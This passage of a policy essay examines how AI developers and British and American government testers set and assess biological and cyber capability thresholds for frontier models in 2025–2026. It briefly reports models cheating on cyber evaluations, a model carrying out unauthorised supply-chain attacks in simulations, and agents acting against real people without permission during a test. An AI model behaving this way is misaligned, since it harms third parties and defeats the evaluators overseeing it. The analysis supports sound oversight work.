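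Anthropic regarded a factor of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and a factor of five or more as a significant one. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it was too close to the limit. That concern was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the factor would have been about 2.9. However, everyone in the trial made critical mistakes, and Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide to real danger than laboratory work.

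Anthropic also gave the model two long planning tasks that it had developed with three private organisations, Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science. A score below 50% would count as evidence that the model was under the threshold, and a score above 80% as evidence that it was over. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. A third test, a set of virology questions from SecureBio, was no longer useful because Anthropic had set the bar at the human experts' average of 22.1%, which its previous model, released under the weaker ASL-2 protections, had already passed.

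One result was below the threshold, another was above it, and a third no longer distinguished between models, so someone had to weigh them. A team at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a second team criticised it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision.

Governments contributed to the testing of Anthropic's model. NNSA tested it for nuclear risk, and the British and American institutes provided analyses of chemical risk. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. Both institutes also tested the classifiers that protected the model, as part of the 2025 collaborations on safeguards. The biology tests that Anthropic described in detail came from its own staff and private firms. Anthropic withheld some sensitive thresholds and results from the public but gave its full assessment to its outside testing partners.

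The company also made choices that greatly affected the outcome, such as measuring the model's help against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Unlike the institutes' comparison with models already on the market, this baseline doesn't rise with every release. It is stricter, and arguably better, because it shows a large change even when that change comes in small steps. But it will also make a model look dangerous for giving help that people can already get elsewhere.

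The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the new classifiers at first covered only biological ones, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic designed them to stop a user from getting help over a long series of steps, not to suppress single facts that anyone can look up. It could exempt organisations it had vetted. It kept the details of its threat models private to avoid encouraging attackers, which is sensible but makes them hard to criticise. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

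### ChatGPT agent and the "High" label

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent. The company classed a model as "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold but would apply the label and its safeguards as a precaution. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post that he believed releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025).

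OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so later improvements that might each look minor could together push a model past it. This is a good answer to the rising baseline problem, but it means the company applied the rule without being able to say when, or whether, the model had passed the threshold.

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours testing a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts were most worried about a novice with resources who kept trying. OpenAI's advisers had also persuaded it to guard against a model helping experts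 directly, although this was not part of its formal threshold.

OpenAI then sorted biological questions into three groups. The model would refuse all help with making weapons, and it would give general scientific explanations. For the group in between, "high risk dual use" biology, it would never give detailed practical help, even though OpenAI recognised that this group includes work on vaccines and medicines. Researchers who needed such help would have to apply to a trusted access programme that OpenAI was building, and the company would judge their safety controls and their purpose.

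The lack of a public rule matters most in this middle category. A developer that refuses to help with a weapon is enforcing a ban that nearly every state has accepted, but one that refuses detailed help to a vaccine researcher in Senegal is restricting lawful and useful work on the authority of its own estimate of the risk. That estimate may well be right, but if OpenAI rejects her application, there is no equivalent of the agency that must review Restricted Data.

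Software also has trouble identifying the boundary. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's main biological monitor caught 84% of the content it should have caught, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI said it preferred to catch more dangerous content even if that sometimes meant blocking safe uses. The nuclear classifier scored much better, but Anthropic tested it on clear examples, so the two results are not directly comparable.

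Private organisations did most of the testing that OpenAI described. SecureBio and Signature Science examined what the model could do, and 16 people with relevant doctorates tried to get past its safeguards. These 16 testers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of those, OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided on review that the content was permissible. The testers also reported 25 cases in which the model had been too cautious.

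AISI was testing the same safeguards against OpenAI's own definition of misuse, so it could show when a forbidden answer got through. It did not set out in this work to settle whether OpenAI had forbidden the right answers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, did comment on the decision itself, praising OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had definitive evidence. OpenAI soon applied the same label to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

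The two companies' thresholds were very similar. Anthropic's concerned people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's concerned novices. This may be partly because both companies took advice from SecureBio and Signature Science. The similarity makes it less likely that either company chose its threshold arbitrarily. It also means that a small group of American specialists may have had more influence than either government institute over which biology questions AI models will answer.

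### The thresholds of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covered help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covered help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgment went further than its decision about Opus 4, when it simply could not rule out the danger.

The judgment about CB-2 was more delicate. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model might greatly help a capable group without helping it make anything new. But someone else reading the same evidence might have set the threshold at significant help to such a group, whether or not the weapon was novel.

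Government testers can supply evidence for a judgment like this, but they had no formal say in it. No statute defines CB-1 or CB-2, so a government that disagreed with Anthropic would have had no existing biological threshold to cite.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial, the kind of evidence both companies had lacked in 2025. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

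The trial was too small to prove that the companies' worries were unfounded. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI users' success rate runs from about a fifth of the other group's rate to nearly three times it. To have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had.

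The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If the models of mid-2025 had made novices five times as likely to succeed, about 25 of the 77 should have finished. The trial also supports Anthropic's warning that a written plan is a weak guide to practical ability. Claude had more than doubled people's scores on paper, but the trial found no gain of that size in the laboratory. The results slightly strengthen the case that the risk from novices was probably overstated in 2025.

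But both companies had said only that they couldn't rule out that their models gave novices this ability. The trial doesn't rule it out either, because its results are compatible with almost a threefold increase. It also doesn't confirm that the precaution was necessary. The AI users succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but the two groups did not differ significantly in completing the whole set. How much doubt is enough to justify restrictions depends on how bad the harm would be and how much useful research the restrictions prevent, and the trial measured neither.

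The result is still less informative about later models. A model that doesn't help a novice in 2025 may have a successor that does, and Anthropic's CB-1 judgment was about successors. Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results more than six months after the models they tested, by which time developers had released stronger ones. Unless a company holds a model back for most of a year, it will have to decide whether the model has crossed a biological threshold before such a trial can produce results.

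## British cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A cyber test runs entirely on computers, so it can keep up with new models much better than a laboratory trial with novices. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought was too good at hacking for general release. AISI published its own test results for the model on 13 April.

### Project Glasswing

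Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers), some of them decades old. It promised not to release the model to the public and instead set up Project Glasswing to let technology vendors use the model to find and fix such flaws. AISI's results came later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

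AISI's published report therefore can't have influenced Anthropic's decision. Private findings might have, since AISI didn't date its tests and may have started them before the announcement, but nothing in its account suggests that Anthropic was waiting for them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI also expressed no opinion on whether Anthropic should have held the model back or whom it should have given access. Its advice was for organisations that might be attacked, and most of it was basic, such as installing security updates, controlling access and keeping good logs.

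AISI also did not check the thousands of zero-days. The blog post *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32-step attack line* notes that the evidence for Anthropic's larger claims came mostly from Anthropic, with little public detail. AISI measured a related ability by testing whether the model could break into a network that AISI had built.

### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI first gave Mythos Preview hidden-string tasks like those of late 2024, when the best models solved fewer than half of the apprentice-level ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

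Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack links many steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

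The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned that this was weak evidence of how well the model can attack such systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network.

Two or three weeks later AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished one of the ranges. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Holding back one model, which was Anthropic's remedy, protects people less if a rival's model can do much the same.

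Then in May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview from the same line of training. This version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

### What ten attempts can establish

Going from three successes to six looks like a doubling in a month, but ten attempts are very few. The Wilson method is a common way of putting a 95% confidence interval around a success rate. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

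(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and 31% to 83% for six in ten, so the two overlap a lot. (The more cautious "exact" method gives 7% to 65% for three in ten.) If both checkpoints really succeeded 45% of the time, ten attempts with each would still produce a gap of three or more successes about one time in four. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, because the earlier one had never solved it.

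One complete run is enough to show that Mythos Preview can finish The Last Ones, as long as the model didn't cheat, but the wide interval leaves a lot of doubt about how reliably it can do so. Cheating is a real concern because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the model didn't cheat, even the bottom of the interval implies a serious risk for a company with a network like this one. At a success rate of 11%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once.

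A narrower interval wouldn't have settled whether Anthropic should release the model, because The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had got it inside, but couldn't say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones.

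Many real organisations are small and weakly defended, and someone worried about them could reasonably think three in ten was far too many. But the result alone wouldn't match OpenAI's example of a "High" model, whose targets are reasonably well defended. Anthropic also had the zero-days as evidence, but AISI hadn't verified that part.

The result also doesn't show which remedy is best. Anthropic could have kept the model to itself, sold it with filters that block hacking requests, or offered the full version to customers it had checked. It instead gave access to a closed group of partners so that defenders would have some time to fix their software before attackers got similar tools. That plan is sensible if such tools are coming anyway, but a test of how well a model attacks a mock company can't show how much time defenders need.

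### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI made a similar judgment about GPT-6 Astra in September and chose a different remedy. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber, the higher of its two thresholds. OpenAI released it two days later, "minus the part that had earned it the rating", in the words of *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post.

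OpenAI trained and filtered the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced requests, such as writing working code to exploit a flaw, but the model still had those capabilities. Vetted security specialists would gradually get a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт. OpenAI let subscribers use the model and relied on these refusals as a safeguard, whereas Anthropic kept most people from using Claude Mythos Preview at all.

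AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair that the institute had tested Astra before its public release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. De Zoete didn't claim that AISI had chosen or endorsed the rating.

On 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software it depends on) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's refusals are based on a different threat model. Checking users' identities won't help much if a model attacks targets without being asked.

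### The Zero Energy range

On 1 December AISI published a much harder test of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November. The range, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the range's security design.

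Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI planted no attack route in this one, so it couldn't be sure beforehand that any existed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the protections, which included separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no login details, and had to recover the password hash of the research section's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on a Windows network an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

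| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's equipment. Several headlines gave the time as five hours, including Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest of the 12 runs took that long, and the median run took about three times as long.

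The small number of runs matters less here because the results were so uniform. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 is 76% to 100%. But all the attempts were on one network, so the interval measures only how reliably the model beats Zero Energy. More runs on that network would give no direct evidence about another company with a different set-up.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The models also surprised the testers by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to check them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

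### How far the result reaches

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the public versions perform.

The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as internal. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still started without a password. AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in a simulated network.

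In April AISI had said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy had only automatic protection on each machine. It had no security team, human or AI, that could notice and remove an intruder. A run of 15 or 40 hours would give such a team a fair amount of time to do so. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that most companies have.

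Some of these differences would make a real company harder to attack, but others would make it easier, since real users click on malicious links and old equipment often has known security flaws. AISI thought the test probably understated what the models could do, calling it "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post that The Jakarta Post quotes. Better tools, a bigger budget or a human partner might improve the results. This is fair, but it doesn't make up for the router mistake. Next time, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the mistake helped.

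AISI ran all of these tests without internet access, a sensible precaution because removing a model's safeguards to test its capabilities creates some risk. Earlier in 2026, during one of AISI's routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident and in October described security changes to its tests.

### The NCSC's warning and OpenAI's reply

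Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He wrote the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a companion post to AISI's, for organisations that might be attacked. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. But he said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

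Haigh advised taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fixing known flaws within hours instead of days, and treating any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He acknowledged that this advice wasn't new, and it included no requests to OpenAI.

He also expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He based this on AISI's finding that such models trail the best closed ones by several months. But AISI cautioned when it published the estimate in July that the gap didn't predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps, such as that of Mythos Preview. His date is therefore only a reasonable guess, but if it's about right, both companies' restrictions give defenders perhaps a year.

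OpenAI replied that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and that its cyber functions require separate verification. UNIAN's Ukrainian report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* relays the reply from the Guardian. According to the Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI also rates this newer model Critical and sells it to ChatGPT subscribers and developers.

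The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it makes the case for selling Astra depend entirely on the safeguards. If Zero Energy is a good guide, the model without its safeguards can do serious damage for $168, and the public's protection depends on how hard it is to get past the refusals and identity checks, which the Zero Energy test didn't measure. AISI does test safeguards, and in February it described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. OpenAI may have fixed this weakness by November. An outsider would want tests of both Astra's safeguards and its abilities before deciding whether OpenAI was right to sell it.

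### Better judgments or more credible ones

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so people had reason in April to wonder whether Anthropic was exaggerating the dangers of Mythos Preview. AISI had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones from several companies on the same tasks. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes AISI's job as finding out whether the model was a real step change, and treats Anthropic's motives as a separate matter.

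AISI's tests made Anthropic's judgment more credible. It is much less clear whether they improved that judgment, since Anthropic had already acted. The best argument that they did is that AISI described the danger more precisely than the launch had. AISI limited the demonstrated danger to small and weakly defended networks, a narrower threat than the thousands of zero-days had suggested. Anthropic or its critics could use this finding to refine the threat model.

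The evidence for Astra is more mixed. AISI's pre-release tests may have affected the rating or the safeguards, and its earlier work with OpenAI makes this quite plausible, but the December report came too late to affect the rating or the first release. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian account of the test, presents the models' behaviour as support for OpenAI's Critical rating. The behaviour does give the rating some support, but the threshold refers to many well-protected real systems, and AISI had tested one simulated system with a badly configured router.

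OpenAI's forecast also proved more accurate than AISI's. OpenAI put Astra in its highest category in September, while AISI had expected its cyber range to remain an adequate test through the year. This one case doesn't show that developers understand their models better than governments do, but it is a reason not to assume that the government tester is always more cautious or better informed.

AISI's findings can also be taken to show more than they do. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government said that AISI gave it an "independently verified, robust assessment" of what AI can do. That's a fair description of AISI's work on capabilities, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance about the companies' decisions, which AISI hadn't assessed. Infosecurity Magazine went beyond the evidence when it reported that the tests showed the Astra models were far more capable than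 Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. They may be, but AISI had published no Zero Energy result for Mythos Preview.

The tests may have affected governments more than developers. Around the time of the Zero Energy report, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his argument to AISI research on how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. One of the principles Burnham proposed was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage these risks.

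### Who chose the partners

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report from late April, describes Glasswing as a "tightly controlled consortium". Anthropic argued that a slower approach would restrain the arms race that hackers with AI had set off. A small group is also easier to watch, and vendors whose products run on millions of machines can protect many people by fixing one flaw.

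OpenAI objected to this kind of control. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company shouldn't be "the sole determinants" of who gets its tools, and that cyber defence shouldn't be reserved for the biggest firms. OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies and expected to take some guidance on priorities from the White House.

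This is wider than Glasswing, and it gives elected officials some influence. But applicants to OpenAI's programme still had to pass its vetting, and the officials Baker wanted to consult were American. A bank in Nairobi could benefit from either company's plan if a vendor repaired software that the bank uses, but it would have no say in which software was repaired first. AISI's tests didn't help the bank with that, because how well a model attacks a network has little bearing on who deserves early access to it.

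### The five questions

The companies set the thresholds. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical and decided that Astra met it, and Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. The companies and AISI tested the models' cyber capabilities. The NCSC played a small part in the testing by reviewing Zero Energy's design, which helped settle what a well-defended network should look like.

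AISI couldn't overrule either company. The British government lacked the power that the US government used in June, when it ordered Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline. Companies also faced no obvious penalty for refusing AISI access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without giving AISI access, and its approved partners still received the model.

Outsiders could learn far more about government tests than in 2025, when most of the news about them came from the companies. AISI published its success rates, its costs and its mistake with the router, and anyone could dispute its interpretation of them. The public could not repeat the tests, because it lacked access to Mythos Preview and to a version of Astra without safeguards. People who thought the restrictions too strict or too weak could write to the company.

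## The American testing agreements and the classified threshold of 2026

In 2026 AISI published a lot about its cyber tests but left the thresholds to the companies. By contrast, in June President Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, to decide how good at hacking an AI model must be before it needs special treatment, and to use a classified test. His order doesn't mention CAISI, which had signed up three more companies for testing a month earlier.

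### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI would test the companies' models before and after release and carry out related research. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

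CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships, presumably the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit instructions from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy programme. NIST didn't explain which terms had changed, but differences between the two announcements may hint at the changes. In 2024 the institute promised to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with AISI. The 2026 announcement doesn't mention AISI, and one stated purpose is to inform the government about "the state of international AI competition". Any product improvements remain voluntary.

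Other agencies take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of government specialists convened by CAISI. The specialists regularly give CAISI feedback on its work, and evaluators from across the government may join the tests. When the taskforce began in November 2024, its members came from the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health.

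By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST didn't name the models or give any results. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but has revealed little about how it evaluates language models, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out. Companies have a fair claim to confidentiality before a launch, but that claim is weaker once anyone can buy the model and the main thing still hidden is the government's findings.

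### CAISI's directors and the dispute with Anthropic

CAISI hired Collin Burns, who had previously worked at Anthropic, as its director in April and lost him within days. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that officials demanded his resignation after the White House realised where he had worked.

Such a tie is a reasonable concern, because a person who tests a company's products shouldn't be too close to the company, and Burns would have been testing his former employer's models. But the reports concern his ties to Anthropic in particular, and the administration seems to have been more relaxed about other links to the industry. David Sacks, its AI czar until March, was a technology venture capitalist.

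The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over limits the company wanted on military uses of its models. Shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in early June, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

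A government tester can be independent of the companies it tests without being independent of the politicians above it. Removing Burns may have made CAISI slightly more independent of the companies, but it probably made it less independent of the politicians, because his successors could see that they might lose the job over a connection to a company out of favour. That isn't evidence that anyone changed a test result. But CAISI was testing Anthropic's models alongside those of its rivals while another part of the same government was fighting Anthropic in court, and it left most of its results unpublished, though publishing them is the obvious protection against bias.

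Burns's successor, Chris Fall, reportedly took part in talks with Anthropic in June, while an export-control order kept its most advanced models offline. Fall resigned in July, and the administration gave no reason. The same month, the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. According to NDTV, the Commerce Department took part but CAISI did not. Gold Eagle is only one initiative, but CAISI's absence fits the way Trump's June order divided up the work.

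### What the order of 2 June provides

Trump had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to do anything that could impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. An early draft would have made the review of new models mandatory. The final text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its third section contains the provisions on new models.

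Section 3(a) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. This could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, assumes the director does both.

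He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and, as appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a consulting role in designing the process, but he doesn't have to consult it on the determination, so the government's main AI testers have no guaranteed say in the main federal AI threshold.

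Section 3(b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model, perhaps one still in development, is a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmark.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.
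5. The developer releases the model more widely when it sees fit.

Because the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell from public information whether its model is covered. It has to ask the government or rely on what officials have told it privately.

The 30 days are only part of the possible delay. They come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the assessment or the partner stage may take. If the assessment took two weeks, the government used its full 30 days, and the partners had the model for six weeks, the public would wait 86 days. Six weeks is a reasonable guess for the partner stage. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic's partners had already had Mythos Preview for eight weeks, and the company was expanding access from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*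 (2026).

The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Elsewhere it encourages access for American agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These choices are sensible if the aim is to protect the United States, and the opening section states that aim openly, with a commitment to enhance "both our national security and our global AI dominance".

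Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Developers can therefore release a covered model without showing it to anyone, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. Section 5(c) adds, in wording standard to executive orders, that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order to challenge the decision.

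The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, so the companies' own thresholds remain the only ones for biology.

### The framework that stayed unpublished

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that a White House official said they had finished on time and that talks on the next steps were under way. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

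The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) asked about it in a report on growing worries about AI threats, and on 13 October, ten weeks after its completion. On the latter date, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to AISI. The framework probably remained private through December, though the evidence is weak: neither the Associated Press's report on federal AI testing in November nor the White House's account of a meeting with developers in December mentions a release.

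The order doesn't obviously require the voluntary framework to be kept secret. Section 3(a) makes the benchmarking process classified, but section 3(b), which covers the framework, contains no such instruction. The government could describe the procedure, including its deadlines and the rules for choosing partners, without revealing any of the NSA's test questions. It's also odd to invite companies to volunteer without telling all of them what the framework involves. A large developer that helped design it presumably knows what it would be agreeing to, but a smaller one about to build its first dangerous model may not.

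### Whether the threshold should be secret

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. If the NSA published its tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of the models' abilities. The tasks might also reveal which attacks the NSA considers difficult, from which a hostile intelligence service could infer something about American methods and defences.

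The case for hiding the threshold is weaker, but it has some merit. Attackers could use a published threshold to estimate how capable a model can be without attracting the government's attention, and so decide which models to try first. Foreign developers could use it as a target. A company could also avoid the review by tuning its model to score just below the threshold.

OpenAI has published a description of its own "Critical" threshold for cyber, and attackers don't seem to have gained much from it. They can find out what a released model does by using it. Large developers are the companies most likely to tune a model to the classified threshold, and they may already know where it is, since the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers.

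De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. She argues that the government can publish thresholds while keeping its methods secret, because it has done so for decades in export controls. The encryption rules, for instance, specified key lengths in bits, so a company could look up its obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

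The comparison is useful but imperfect, because skill at hacking can't be measured as simply as the length of an encryption key. De Mooy suggests either describing the capabilities that trigger a review or using a public screen based on computing power. A description would be vaguer than a key length, and computing power is a crude guide to what a model can do. But even with a crude public screen, a developer would know when to contact the government, and the precise test could follow in private.

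In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. If the benchmark contains a mistake, only a small group has the access and expertise to catch it. This worry is realistic, because AISI made a mistake with the router in its Zero Energy range. AISI published the error, so readers could discount the result a little. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold without anyone outside finding out.

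Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision. Liu doesn't propose publishing the benchmark, but she wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions an organisation performs.

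This would be a clear improvement, and it would address most of the arguments for secrecy because the assessors would have security clearances. It would probably catch technical mistakes. It would do less about political pressure, because the centres depend on the same government for funding, and the public still couldn't judge whether the threshold is in the right place. A foreign user would learn only who qualifies as a partner.

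### The October duty to report incidents

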